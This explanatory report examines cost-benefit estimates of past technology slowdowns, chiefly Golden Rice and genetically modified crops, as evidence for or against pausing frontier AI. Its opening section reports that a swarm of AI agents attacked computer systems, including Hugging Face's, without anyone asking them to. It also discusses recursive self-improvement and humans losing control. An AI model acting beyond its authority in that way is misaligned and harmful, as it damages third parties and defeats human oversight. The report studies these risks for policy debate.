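# Estimated costs and benefits of past technology slowdowns as evidence for pausing frontier AI

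## What an AI pause would be, and why past slowdowns are cited

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the training of their successors. To train a model, a company runs thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, adjusting the model's internal numbers until it can write software, work through a medical case or prove a theorem. Only a few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train frontier models, and they now use their latest models to help build the next ones.

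Since 2023, scientists, campaigners and some AI company leaders have proposed slowing the development of frontier AI. A slowdown is any policy or pressure that makes a technology arrive or spread later than it otherwise would. A pause is a slowdown that deliberately halts the training or release of more capable frontier models, for a fixed time or until some condition is met.

Nobody has tried a long pause in frontier AI, so supporters and opponents both look to technologies that societies have held back. Genetically modified crops, nuclear power and new medicines have faced bans, long reviews or increasingly strict rules. Researchers have estimated the lives and money lost to some of those delays, and the harm the delays prevented. The estimates vary considerably in quality, and even a sound one may not apply to AI.

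### The proposals, from a few weeks to no fixed end

The idea of a pause first drew wide attention in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signatories (31,810 by the institute's count) asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, but no leading laboratory did.

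Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks that request came too early. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay by Amodei, argues that the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or carry out any serious deception, so researchers would have had little to study during a pause. Amodei's view on speed has since changed because AI has begun to accelerate AI development and because, in the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei now believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger if developers spent it on alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what their makers intend.

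Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlines a possible US law. After training a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using that model to improve the capabilities of later ones. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. The purpose is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their own successors without human intervention or understanding. This is a slowdown rather than a pause, since training would continue. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable" and argues that authoritarian states must not develop the technology first, that its benefits are great, and that careful developers can build it safely.

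Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) links the shorter period to pressure from investors, though Amodei says the period may get longer. Companies have also delayed or paused their own work voluntarily. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports a delay of at least six weeks at Anthropic, and *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Axios, 2026) reports a partial pause at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack.

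A wait of two or three months per model would probably delay superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, by far less than a year. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested waiting periods in an AI Futures Project simulation of how fast AI improves once AI does the research. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The effect is small because research continues during the wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. That explanation does not depend on the details of the simulation, but the exact number of days deserves little weight because nobody has observed the process being simulated.

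Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, makes a more generous calculation but still finds the result unsatisfactory. If six more generations of models remain before humans lose control, and no progress happens during each 14-day wait, the gain is 6 × 14 = 84 days. Häggström wants the companies to stop outright, whether or not their competitors do.

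*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July 2026 letter signed by more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI research. The signatories argue that society may need more time at some point, but that competition discourages any one company or country from slowing down alone, and the means of slowing everyone together do not yet exist. As The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out, the letter does not call for a stop or a pause. It also does not specify when a slowdown should begin or how long it should last.

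The longest proposed pause comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence built with anything like present techniques would lead to human extinction. They want a treaty under which nations would enforce a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. The philosopher Nick Bostrom notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that the treaty would have no end date, although Yudkowsky and Soares seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after some very long delay.

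Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the same institute have drafted an agreement along these lines, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Governments would prohibit training runs that use more than 10²⁴ FLOP (arithmetic operations), and would have to approve and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. The upper limit is low by present standards. Training DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two models that anyone can download, took roughly four and five times as much computation, respectively. Outside monitored facilities, nobody could gather more computing power than that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in total in 2025.

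People could keep using current AI under this agreement. The halt on new capabilities would last until developers could build superintelligence safely, which could take decades, and Scher and colleagues accept that the world would forgo beneficial AI in the meantime. They also think the halt must cover every country. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. A 2025 public statement similarly calls for no superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus on its safety and strong public support. The AI Safety Newsletter reports that more than 50,000 people signed it.

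### Four ways to slow a technology

The past cases that people cite in this debate are of different kinds, and so are the AI proposals.

| Way of slowing | How it works | Example | Nearest AI proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium | Researchers or governments halt the work and mean to resume it | In 1974 biologists called a halt to certain gene-splicing experiments; a conference at Asilomar, California, agreed on safety rules the next year | The 2023 letter; the draft agreement of Scher and colleagues |
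| Slow approval | A product has to wait until a regulator has examined it | The US Food and Drug Administration must find a new medicine safe and effective before a company may sell it | Amodei's waiting period |
| Tightening rules | The technology stays legal, but new requirements add time and cost | US regulators in the 1970s added safety requirements while nuclear plants were under construction | The risk assessments, audits and resident evaluators in Amodei's outline of a law |
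| Phase-out | A government closes a technology already in use, on a schedule | Germany shut its last three reactors in April 2023 | None of those above |

The matches are loose. A drug review ends when the evidence satisfies the regulator, whereas Amodei's waiting period ends after a set number of days unless the agency extends it. The waiting period also restricts what a company does with a model internally, which has no close counterpart in drug regulation. The draft agreement imposes a moratorium above its upper threshold and an approval system below it. A moratorium that lasts for decades may be hard to tell from a ban. The employees' letter has no row of its own because its signatories ask for the ability to impose a moratorium, or a milder measure, later.

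None of the AI proposals above matches the phase-out, because none would withdraw a model that people already use. This makes their costs harder to measure. When a government closes a working power station, other stations have to replace its electricity, and researchers can measure what those stations burn. The cost of the AI proposals would be the loss of what later models would have done, which nobody has a record of.

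### How researchers add up the two sides

Estimates of a slowdown's effects cover foregone benefit, which is the good the technology would have done in the time lost, and avoided harm, which is the damage it would have done in that time. Neither appears in statistics, because both depend on the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the slowdown. Researchers have to estimate the counterfactual, for instance from a country that did not slow down or from how fast the technology was spreading beforehand. If they get it wrong, the result can be badly wrong even when the arithmetic is correct. For example, a calculation that assumes farmers would have planted a banned seed overstates the ban's foregone benefit if they would have refused the seed anyway.

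Researchers can compare deaths at different ages by counting the life-years lost. A life-year is one year of one person's life, so the death of someone with 40 years left is a loss of 40 life-years. A disability-adjusted life year, or DALY, is one year of healthy life lost to death or illness. Researchers give each condition a weight between 0 (full health) and 1 (as bad as death), so two years with a condition of weight 0.25 count as half a DALY.

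To compare deaths with costs, economists also put a money value on a life, usually based on what people will pay to reduce a small risk of dying. If each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life would be $10 million. US federal agencies use somewhat higher figures. Poorer people can pay less for the same safety, so the method gives lower values in poor countries, and the choice of figure can change a study's total severalfold.

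Discounting reduces the weight of later benefits and costs by a fixed percentage for each year of delay. At a 3% discount rate, a life-year ten years from now counts as 1/1.03¹⁰, or about 0.74, of a life-year today, and one fifty years from now counts as about 0.23.

In a hypothetical case, a regulator delays a medicine for five years. The medicine would have prevented 1,000 deaths a year among people with 20 years left to live, so the foregone benefit is 5 × 1,000 × 20 = 100,000 life-years. There was also a 1-in-10 chance that the medicine had a hidden fault that would have killed 20,000 similar people without the extra testing. The avoided harm is therefore 0.1 × 20,000 × 20 = 40,000 life-years, and the delay did more harm than good. If the fault would have killed 100,000 people instead, the avoided harm would be 200,000 life-years and the delay would have done more good than harm. Discounting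 at 3% reduces each 20 years of life to about 15 on both sides, so it could change the result only if the benefits and harms fell at different times.

Most of the dispute over AI concerns tail risk, the economists' term for a small or uncertain chance of a very large loss. That kind of risk reversed the verdict in the medicine example, and good records of how many people the medicine saved would not help anyone estimate it.

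Bostrom weighs the costs and benefits of superintelligence in the same way. Roughly 170,000 people die every day, and a successful superintelligence might prevent many of these deaths by curing disease and ageing, but it might also kill everyone. Bostrom counts only people who are alive now, and including future generations would give extinction far more weight. In this model, a 3% discount rate favours a later launch. Most of the gain is extra centuries of life, which are far off and so lose most of their value, while the danger of the launch itself is close. If life after a successful launch were much better as well as longer, discounting could instead favour an earlier launch.

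### Two inferences from the record

People draw opposite lessons about AI from past slowdowns. The premises behind both could be true, because a slowdown can do more harm than good and still leave a society well off.

Opponents of a pause argue that past slowdowns did more harm than good, because they delayed large benefits while the feared harms mostly turned out to be small or never came. They think AI is a similar case, so governments should not pause it. The economist Robin Hanson argues along these lines.

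Supporters of a pause point out that societies have held back valuable technologies, sometimes for decades, and still prospered. The researcher Jeffrey Heninger draws on this record. Supporters argue that societies could therefore withstand a pause in frontier AI too, even if it meant losing real benefits.

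## How the cost of a delay is calculated: the case of Golden Rice

Scientists genetically modified Golden Rice to make beta-carotene, which the human body turns into vitamin A. Ordinary white rice contains no beta-carotene, so children who eat little else often lack vitamin A. The deficiency can blind them, and it weakens their immune systems, which makes them more likely to die of measles and diarrhoea.

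The first prototype of Golden Rice dates from 1999, yet no country grows it commercially today. Several researchers have estimated the deaths and financial losses caused by the delay. They publish their inputs, so anyone can redo the calculations with other assumptions and see which ones most affect the results.

### From the prototype to the courts

Ingo Potrykus, one of the inventors, licensed the rice to the Philippine Rice Research Institute (PhilRice), a government body, in January 2001. The version that developers now offer, GR2E, dates from about 2004, according to *Golden Rice, VAD, Covid and Public Health* by Dubock, Wesseler and colleagues. GR2E is an "event", meaning one particular insertion of the new genes into the rice genome. Breeders must then cross it into the varieties that local farmers plant.

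By May 2018, food regulators in Australia and New Zealand, Canada and the United States had found Golden Rice safe, according to PhilRice, and the Philippine regulator agreed in December 2019. In July 2021, the Philippines became the first country to approve commercial planting. Bangladesh's rice institute applied for approval in 2017 and has not received a decision.

The Philippine permit lasted less than three years. In October 2022, Masipag, a network of farmers and scientists, and Greenpeace Southeast Asia led a petition to the Supreme Court, the Inquirer reports. They sought a writ of kalikasan, a legal remedy that protects the constitutional right to a healthy environment. Opponents feared harm to rice biodiversity and human health. Mongabay's *Is the genetically modified, nutrient-rich Golden Rice as safe as promised?* (2023) reports that they also argued other local crops already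 contain more beta-carotene.

In April 2024 the Court of Appeals revoked the permit. It ordered a stop to commercial planting and field testing until the safety, health and legal issues were resolved, citing a lack of "full scientific certainty" about environmental effects. PhilRice asked the Supreme Court to reverse the decision, as Arcalas reported in *Lift ban on Golden Rice, High Court urged* (2024). The ban was still in force in December 2025 while the Supreme Court reviewed it, according to Manila Bulletin's *Philippines' genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025). Olvera's *Golden Rice Delay Dashboard* (2026) listed the case as pending in June 2026. Philippine regulators approved a different modified rice, high in iron and zinc, in April 2026.

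### The foregone benefit in India

In *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition*, the agricultural economists Wesseler and Zilberman (2014) estimated what India lost by not introducing Golden Rice in 2002, the year by which breeders had expected the first commercial varieties. They took most of their inputs from a 2008 assessment by Stein, Sachdev and Qaim, and used its pessimistic scenario, in which the rice does relatively little good.

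The calculation begins with the burden of vitamin A deficiency, which in India was about 2.3 million DALYs a year, including some 71,600 child deaths. The rest of the burden is blindness, scarred corneas, measles, and night blindness in children and in pregnant or breastfeeding women. The figure of 71,600 appears to cover all child deaths from the deficiency, not just those the rice would prevent. The paper's wording allows either reading, but if the rice prevented all 71,600 deaths, the life-years saved would come to less than three per child.

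The next input is how quickly farmers would take up the seed. Wesseler and Zilberman use a logistic curve, which rises slowly at first, then quickly, then levels off:

share of rice at time t = ρmax / (1 + exp(−α − βt))

Here ρmax is the curve's ceiling, β sets its speed and α sets its starting level. The health benefits follow the same shape. The paper cites a saving of about 204,000 "life-years" a year, roughly 9% of the disease burden. These are disability-adjusted life-years (DALYs), since they include blindness and illness as well as early death.

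Wesseler and Zilberman add up the benefits for all future years, discounted at 3%, and get 5.57 million DALYs. They value each DALY at $500, a deliberately low figure, so the total benefit is $2.784 billion. About three quarters of it comes from preventing irreversible harms such as death and blindness. The discounted costs are $15.6 million for a publicity campaign and $4.3 million for maintaining the seed varieties. Subtracting these from the benefit leaves a net present value of $2.76 billion.

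A ten-year delay moves all of these benefits ten years into the future. At a discount rate of 3% a year, this multiplies their value in 2002 by 0.744, reducing it from $2.76 billion to $2.06 billion, a loss of $707 million. The same factor reduces the 5.57 million DALYs to 4.14 million, a loss of about 1.4 million. Without discounting, the loss is 2.04 million DALYs, or 204,000 a year for ten years.

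The dollar loss is almost exactly the DALY loss multiplied by $500. Using $1,000 per DALY would double the dollar loss without changing the health loss, so the dollar figure adds little evidence. Wesseler and Zilberman describe the life-years as lost "over the past decade", but because adoption rises over time, some of the loss falls later, when adoption in India would have been well ahead if it had started in 2002 rather than 2012.

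### What the $199 million a year measures

The Indian government did not introduce Golden Rice, although it was worth an estimated $2.76 billion to the country. Wesseler and Zilberman infer that officials must have counted some further cost, the "perceived cost". It could include fear of environmental damage, trouble with voters or pressure from campaigners. Because nobody can observe this cost directly, Wesseler and Zilberman calculate how large it would have to be for waiting to be sensible.

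For this they use a real-option model, which gives value to waiting when a decision is hard to undo and information is on its way. The government can introduce the rice now and accept the perceived cost. Or it can wait until it learns whether the feared cost is real, and introduce the rice only if it is not. Waiting is the better choice when the perceived cost exceeds this threshold:

G* = NPV × (μ + (1 − q)h) / (μ + h)

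- G* is the threshold, the smallest perceived cost that justifies waiting.
- NPV is the net present value without the perceived cost, $2.76 billion.
- μ is the discount rate, 0.02955. This is 3% a year converted to a continuous rate.
- h is the rate at which the answer arrives. The average wait is 1/h years, so h = 0.1 means ten years.
- q is the probability that the feared cost turns out to be zero. Wesseler and Zilberman set it at 0.5.

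The formula follows from comparing the two choices. Introducing the rice now is worth NPV − G. Waiting is worth q × NPV × h/(μ + h), because the government gets the benefit only if the fear proves unfounded, and gets it later. With these inputs h/(μ + h) is 0.77, so waiting is worth 0.5 × 2.76 × 0.77 = $1.07 billion. The choices are equally good when G is 2.76 − 1.07, or about $1.70 billion. The formula gives the same answer directly:

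G* = 2.76 × (0.02955 + 0.5 × 0.1) / (0.02955 + 0.1) = 2.76 × 0.614 = $1.70 billion

Spread over ten years at 3% interest, $1.70 billion is $199 million a year.

Now suppose the answer is due in about one year instead of ten, so h = 1:

G* = 2.76 × (0.02955 + 0.5 × 1) / (0.02955 + 1) = 2.76 × 0.514 = $1.42 billion

That is about $167 million a year. A smaller perceived cost is now enough to justify waiting, because the government gives up less while it waits. The perceived cost would have to exceed the entire $2.76 billion if no answer were ever coming (h = 0), but only about half of that if the answer came almost immediately.

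Wesseler and Zilberman conclude that opponents gain most by raising new doubts shortly before a decision. This holds only if officials believe an answer is coming soon. In the model, a delay has value only if people learn something during it, and an AI pause would have to meet the same condition.

The $1.70 billion threshold makes more sense as an average over the good and bad cases than as the cost in the bad case alone. The formula deducts G in full from the value of an immediate launch, although there is a probability q that the feared cost never arises. If the bad case cost $1.70 billion, the government would introduce the rice even after confirming that cost, because the benefit is larger. With even odds, an average of $1.70 billion means a loss of $3.4 billion in the bad case and no loss in the good one.

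On either reading, the $199 million a year is the perceived cost needed to explain the delay, not a measured loss. The loss in the same model is the $707 million, or about $83 million a year when spread over ten years in the same way. Wesseler and Zilberman, the economists who made the calculation, later blurred this difference themselves. In a paper with Dubock and other colleagues, they give 199 dollars a year (omitting "million") as what the delay cost India.

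Wesseler and Zilberman (2016) put the cost at "billions of dollars" in *Golden Rice*, a later reply to critics. Their optimistic scenario supports that figure, since the $11.6 billion threshold they report for it implies a direct loss of about $4.8 billion. The direct loss in their pessimistic scenario is under $1 billion, which is too low to support it.

A more basic problem with inferring what the Indian government feared is that it had no application to decide on. Dubock and colleagues wrote, after the Philippine approval of 2021, that developers had applied to grow the rice in only two countries, Bangladesh and the Philippines. Wesseler and Zilberman blame heavy domestic opposition for the fact that India was not considering the rice, and opposition may well have discouraged developers from applying. But without an application, the lack of approval reveals little about the government's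 own view of the costs. The $707 million figure does not depend on this inference, but it does assume that the rice was ready.

### Whether the rice was ready

The anthropologist Glenn Stone and the rice researcher Dominic Glover argued in 2016 that Golden Rice had not succeeded in the test plots of the Philippine breeding institutes, where the leading work was taking place. Breeders were still struggling to match the yields of the varieties farmers already grew, and nobody had yet submitted the rice to the Philippine regulator for approval. Washington University in St. Louis' *Genetically modified Golden Rice falls short on lifesaving promises* summarises their case.

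Stone and Glover found little evidence that activists had caused the delay. Protesters destroyed a test plot in 2013, but it was one small plot among many planted in several places over many years. Stone accepted that the Philippine Supreme Court's suspension of trials, then a few months old, could slow the work if it lasted, but it could not explain the delay in earlier years. After the Philippines rated the rice safe to eat, researchers from the same project repeated the argument in The Conversation. They wrote in *The Philippines has rated Golden Rice safe* that the rice's remaining problems had little to do with activists, and that farmers might not plant it.

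Wesseler and Zilberman replied in 2016 to earlier criticism by Stone and others on the same point. They say they took 2002 from the expectations of experienced breeders and genetic engineers, and that those expectations failed because of regulation. Regulators approve each event separately, and each approval is expensive. Developers therefore had to choose one event and cross it into local varieties, instead of testing many events in parallel and keeping whichever grew best. On this account, the rules partly caused the poor results in the test plots.

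This is a reasonable argument, but it changes the counterfactual. The original calculation compares India with and without a finished product. The reply compares the breeding programme that existed with a larger and faster one that lighter rules might have allowed, and nobody knows how soon the larger programme would have produced a rice that farmers wanted. The reply also moves much of the blame from campaigners to regulation, although campaigners may have helped make the regulation strict.

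The Philippine record partly supports both sides. Dubock and colleagues report that the planting decision came ten months after PhilRice submitted its data, so most of the twenty years since the licence had passed before the final review began. This fits Stone and Glover's account, but the rules may still have slowed the breeding. In Bangladesh, the delay since 2017 is plainly regulatory, because the application has been pending the whole time.

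The estimate for India depends heavily on when the rice could have been ready. If it could not have been ready before 2007, the delay to 2012 was five years, and the loss falls from 1.4 million DALYs to about 0.76 million. If it could not have been ready before 2012 under any rules, the loss up to 2012 is zero.

### A count of child deaths

Abi Olvera, research director at the Golden Gate Institute for AI, published an estimate of the delay's effects in eleven countries in June 2026. Olvera calculates that the delay caused about 106,000 child deaths between 2006 and 2024 and left 210,000 to 425,000 children blind. Olvera assumes that GR2E was ready by 2005 and that countries would have introduced it one by one between 2006 and 2013.

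India accounts for 79,000 of the deaths, and its figures for 2021 show how the model works. About 665,000 Indian children under five died that year.

1. Olvera attributes 21.9% of those deaths to vitamin A deficiency, from the share of children who are deficient and an assumption that deficiency makes a child 1.75 times as likely to die. That gives about 145,000 deaths.
2. Vitamin A supplements already protect some children. Removing them leaves about 84,000 deaths.
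3. Twelve years after a launch in 2009, farmers and families would have adopted the rice widely enough to reach 33% of the deficient children.
4. The rice would supply about 19% of a child's daily need. Olvera assumes that the first portion of a missing vitamin does the most good, and raises 0.19 to the power 0.6, which gives 0.37.
5. A final factor of 0.75 allows for disagreement among trials about how well vitamin A prevents deaths.

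The result is 84,000 × 0.33 × 0.37 × 0.75, or about 7,800 deaths prevented in India in 2021.

Olvera's published range of 71,000 to 141,000 deaths reflects uncertainty in only the last of these steps. A review of the trials gives a 24% reduction in child deaths by one statistical method and 12% by another in which the largest trial dominates, and Olvera takes the midpoint. The range therefore excludes uncertainty about when the rice was ready, how many people would have eaten it, and how many children still die from the deficiency.

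The blindness figure is weaker. Olvera multiplies the deaths by two to four, a ratio attributed to the World Health Organization. Reason's *Over 100,000 Kids Have Died Due to Greenpeace Blocking Genetically Enhanced Rice* quotes the organisation's familiar statement that 250,000 to 500,000 children with vitamin A deficiency go blind each year and half of them die within twelve months. That statement counts deaths only among children who went blind. Many deficient children die of infections without going blind, so applying the ratio to all deaths probably overstates the number of blind children. Blindness accounts for more than half of the 7 to 12 million years of healthy life lost in Olvera's total.

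### How many children the deficiency still kills

The main objection to Olvera's estimate is that deaths from vitamin A deficiency have fallen steeply. Critics cite the Global Burden of Disease study, an international project that estimates deaths by cause, which puts the worldwide total at about 17,000 in 2021. Olvera's model implies about 63,000 deaths in India alone that year, after the allowances for supplements and the trials.

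Dubock and colleagues, who strongly support Golden Rice, describe the same decline. Vitamin A deficiency caused 23–34% of deaths among children under five worldwide in the 1990s, but only about 2% by 2013. Supplements were one reason, but measles vaccination and cleaner water also helped, because deficient children die mostly of infections. Olvera's calculation does account for the fall in the number of deficient children and in child deaths overall. But it uses the same 1.75 through 2024, and that figure comes from research in the 1980s and early 1990s, when a deficient child was much more likely to catch measles.

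Dubock and colleagues point out that the 2013 estimate counts only deaths recorded as measles or diarrhoea, and that records in remote districts are patchy, so the true share may be higher than 2%. It would have to be several times higher to match Olvera's model, which attributes about 11% of Indian child deaths in 2013 to the deficiency after the same two allowances. The assessment that Wesseler and Zilberman used for India in the early 2000s also gives a much lower figure than Olvera's model, 71,600 deaths a year compared with about 173,000 for 2010.

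Even the 2% figure can produce an inflated total. Dubock and colleagues estimate that vitamin A deficiency killed 8,826 children in Bangladesh in 2019, and warn that ten years of delay there will mean more than 85,000 deaths, at least some of them avoidable. They apply a death rate of 3.08% to all 14.3 million children under five, then attribute 2% of the resulting deaths to the deficiency. But 3.08% appears to be a newborn's chance of dying before age five, and they treat it as a yearly rate. In Olvera's data, roughly 50,000 young children died in Bangladesh that year, and 2% of that is about 1,000.

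### How many people would have eaten it

Olvera assumes that Golden Rice would eventually replace up to 70% of home-grown rice and reach half that level after eight years. This assumption is based partly on IR8, a 1960s rice variety that spread quickly across Asia and gave farmers much larger harvests. Golden Rice offers no such advantage, since it yields at best as much as the variety that breeders crossed it into. Dubock and colleagues acknowledge that farmers would have little reason to choose it unless consumers asked for it, and suggest that governments guarantee a price or serve the rice in schools.

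Consumers might well ask for Golden Rice. *Building Public Trust and Improving Market Access Could Strengthen Golden Rice Acceptance* (2026), published by ISAAA, an organisation that promotes crop biotechnology, reports a survey of 333 Filipino adults by researchers at Mapúa University. Willingness to eat the rice was most strongly linked to reliable information and to confidence that shops would stock it. But what people say in a survey is weak evidence of what they would keep buying for years, and no country has grown the rice for long enough to provide better evidence.

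Beta-carotene also breaks down in storage. Olvera assumes that 65% survives three to six months in a tropical climate, but the study cited for this figure found only about 13% left after ten weeks.

Olvera publishes the full formula and its inputs, so readers can change the inputs one at a time. The table shows the results of doing this for India.

| Change to Olvera's inputs | Child deaths in India from the delay, to 2024 |
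|---|---|
| None | 79,000 |
| Uptake levels off at 35% instead of 70% | 39,000 |
| 13% of the beta-carotene survives storage instead of 65% | 30,000 |
| India introduces the rice in 2014 instead of 2009 | 27,000 |
| The deficiency causes 2% of child deaths throughout | 16,000 |
| India introduces the rice in 2019 | 4,400 |
| 35% uptake, a 2014 start and 2% of child deaths together | 2,900 |

The starting date has such a large effect because adoption takes many years. A launch in 2019 would have reached few children by 2024, when the count stops, and many more afterwards. Those rows therefore leave out the part of the loss that falls after 2024.

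Even the estimate in the last row is thousands of child deaths, so the delay can't be called harmless. The calculations also leave out any harm that the delay might have prevented. The food regulators who reviewed the rice found it safe to eat, so the delay is unlikely to have prevented much harm to health, but the court was mainly concerned about the environment.

The estimates also reflect the length of a delay regardless of its cause, so the totals would be the same if slow breeding had caused all of it. Yet Reason's headline blames Greenpeace for all the deaths Olvera estimated, and Scientific American's *Golden Rice Opponents Should Be Held Accountable for Health Problems* treated Wesseler and Zilberman's 1.4 million life-years as harm caused by opposition.

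## What slower approval of genetically modified crops cost and avoided

Unlike Golden Rice, other genetically modified crops have a long record of use. Farmers in some countries have planted them since 1996, while governments elsewhere kept them out. Economists can therefore compare the two groups of countries and check some of the forecasts against what happened.

Almost all of these crops are insect-resistant, herbicide-tolerant, or both. Insect-resistant crops contain genes from the bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* (Bt), so the plant produces a toxin that kills certain larvae. Herbicide-tolerant crops survive a weedkiller, usually glyphosate, so farmers can spray it over the whole field. Both traits reduce the share of the harvest that pests and weeds destroy, but they don't increase the yield of healthy plants where there are no pests or weeds.

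### Who went ahead and who held back

Farmers in the United States, Canada, Argentina, Mexico, Australia and China quickly adopted genetically modified seeds (Hansen and Wingender, 2022, *National and global impacts of genetically modified crops*). In Europe, the crops arrived during the scandal over mad cow disease. Approval also took longer there than in the United States, which gave campaigners time to organise, and for several years the EU approved no new genetically modified crops. Much of Africa did not adopt the crops either, partly because governments feared losing exports to Europe.

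Small differences in procedure could decide whether a country introduced genetically modified crops. Bolivia and Colombia let developers run risk assessments and field trials at the same time, and approved crops before opposition spread from Europe. Peruvian law required developers to do one after the other, and the attempt to introduce the crops there failed.

Many African governments concluded that they needed a biosafety law before they could approve any genetically modified crop. Uganda's science council refused field trials of modified cotton and maize in 2000, partly because the country had no biosafety policy. Kenya banned modified crops in 2012, citing health concerns. India approved insect-resistant cotton in 2002, and by 2014 it made up 95% of the country's cotton crop. But *Suppressing Growth* (Giddings, Atkinson and Wu, 2016) reports that an Indian environment minister stopped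 an insect-resistant aubergine and admitted that the decision was political.

Hansen and Wingender count 29 countries that allow farmers to grow genetically modified crops and another 42 that only allow imports. Before 1996 the two groups had similar incomes, growing conditions and farm productivity. Hansen and Wingender argue that public opposition and its timing mostly determined which countries approved cultivation. If so, the import-only countries show roughly what would have happened in the others had they not grown the crops.

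### Forecasts made before approval

*Foregone benefits of important food crop improvements in Sub-Saharan Africa* (Wesseler, Smart and colleagues, 2017) forecast the cost of delaying insect-resistant cowpea (a protein-rich bean) in Nigeria, insect-resistant maize in Kenya and disease-resistant cooking banana in Uganda. Wesseler and Zilberman, who produced the Golden Rice estimate for India, both worked on this study.

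Wesseler and colleagues add up two kinds of benefit. The economic benefit is that farmers produce food more cheaply and buyers pay less for it. The health benefit is a fall in stunting, in which poor nutrition or health leaves a child far too short for their age. They value each avoided case of stunting at $1,000. They assume that the new seed spreads gradually to 40% of the crop over 20 years, and discount at 4%.

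| Crop and country | Cost of one year's delay | Cost of ten years' delay | Lives lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cowpea, Nigeria | $33–46 million | $279–392 million | 100–3,000 for one year |
| Maize, Kenya | $22–50 million | $184–419 million | 440–4,000 |
| Banana, Uganda | $57–97 million | $479–819 million | 500–5,500 |

The range of lives is much wider than the range of dollars because more of its assumptions vary. The dollar figures all use the same uptake, 40% after 20 years, and differ only in how much extra food reduces stunting. The simpler method assumes that a crop supplying 1% of people's energy needs reduces stunting by 1%. The alternative, based on earlier research by Smith and Haddad, gives an effect about 3.6 times smaller for Nigerian cowpea and almost ten times smaller for Kenyan maize.

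In their estimates of deaths, Wesseler and colleagues also vary the ceiling on uptake from 40% to 100% and let farmers reach it in 10 years instead of 20. Raising the ceiling to 100% should multiply the benefit by 2.5, and the choice of stunting method brings the combined factor to about nine. The estimates for Nigeria span a thirtyfold range, and the rest of it presumably comes from the speed of uptake and from rounding.

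The upper figure for Nigeria also depends on a questionable input. Wesseler and colleagues assume that the new cowpea yields 12.5% more when they calculate the economic benefit, but that each person eats 25% more of it when they calculate the health benefit. But they leave out cowpea's protein and count only its energy, which could make their estimate of the health benefit too low.

The death figures for Kenya and Uganda are harder to interpret. The paper describes them as lives that could have been saved if the crops had arrived in 2006 and 2007, but it also describes its death figures as the effect of a one-year delay, so they might cover one year or about ten. The Ugandan figure, like the estimate for Golden Rice, also assumes that the crop was ready when it may not have been. Field trials of the banana only began in 2007, and Wesseler and colleagues could not find out what had happened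 to it since.

The largest forecast is that restrictions on modified crops could cost poorer countries up to $1.5 trillion by 2050. It comes from *Suppressing Growth*, which Giddings and colleagues wrote for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that campaigns against restrictions on new technology.

Giddings and colleagues start with the crops grown in low-income and lower-middle-income countries, which were worth about $441 billion in 2013 and would be worth $928 billion in 2050 on past trends. They take an average yield gain of 22% from studies of modified maize, soybean and cotton, and assume that by 2050 farmers plant modified varieties on 80% of the land under every crop. Output in 2050 would then be 17.6% higher (0.22 × 0.8 = 0.176). The $1.5 trillion is the sum of the yearly gaps between two of their projected output paths from 2015 to 2050, or roughly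 6% of the output they project for those years.

Most of the total therefore comes from seeds that did not exist, since, as Giddings and colleagues note, no company had commercialised modified rice, wheat or sorghum. They also assume that these crops would gain as much as cotton, which suffers unusually heavy pest damage. Their figure for existing crops is far smaller, at about $1 billion for Africa in 2013. They also misreport another estimate, presenting the $199 million a year from the Golden Rice model for India as the cost of opposition in the Philippines.

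### What happened where farmers grew the crops

Hansen and Wingender used the uneven spread of approvals to measure the effect on yields across 120 countries. Their method is called triple differences. As an invented example, suppose that after a country approves modified maize, its maize yields rise by 30% and its wheat yields by 10%. Wheat had the same weather and farm policies but no modified varieties, so the 20-point gap might be due to the new seed, though some of it may reflect improvements in maize farming everywhere. If maize yields also rose 5 points more than wheat yields in countries that banned the seed, the estimated effect of approval is 20 − 5 = 15 points.

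In the real data, yields of the approved crops were on average about 40% higher after ten years than they would otherwise have been. Cotton gained most, and warm, poor countries gained more than cool, rich ones because they have more pests and their farmers can afford fewer other ways to control them. Hansen and Wingender estimate that modified maize would raise yields by 64% in a country like India. In a country like the United States, only cotton yields rose, although farmers there still plant other modified crops because they reduce the cost of controlling pests and weeds. The National Academies' *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016), a review by the leading US scientific advisory body, also found no clear effect on the growth of national US yields.

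Hansen and Wingender calculate that genetically modified crops added $39 billion to the value of the world's farm output in 2019, and that they would have added another $69 billion if there had been no bans over the previous ten years. Sub-Saharan Africa lost the most relative to the size of its economy.

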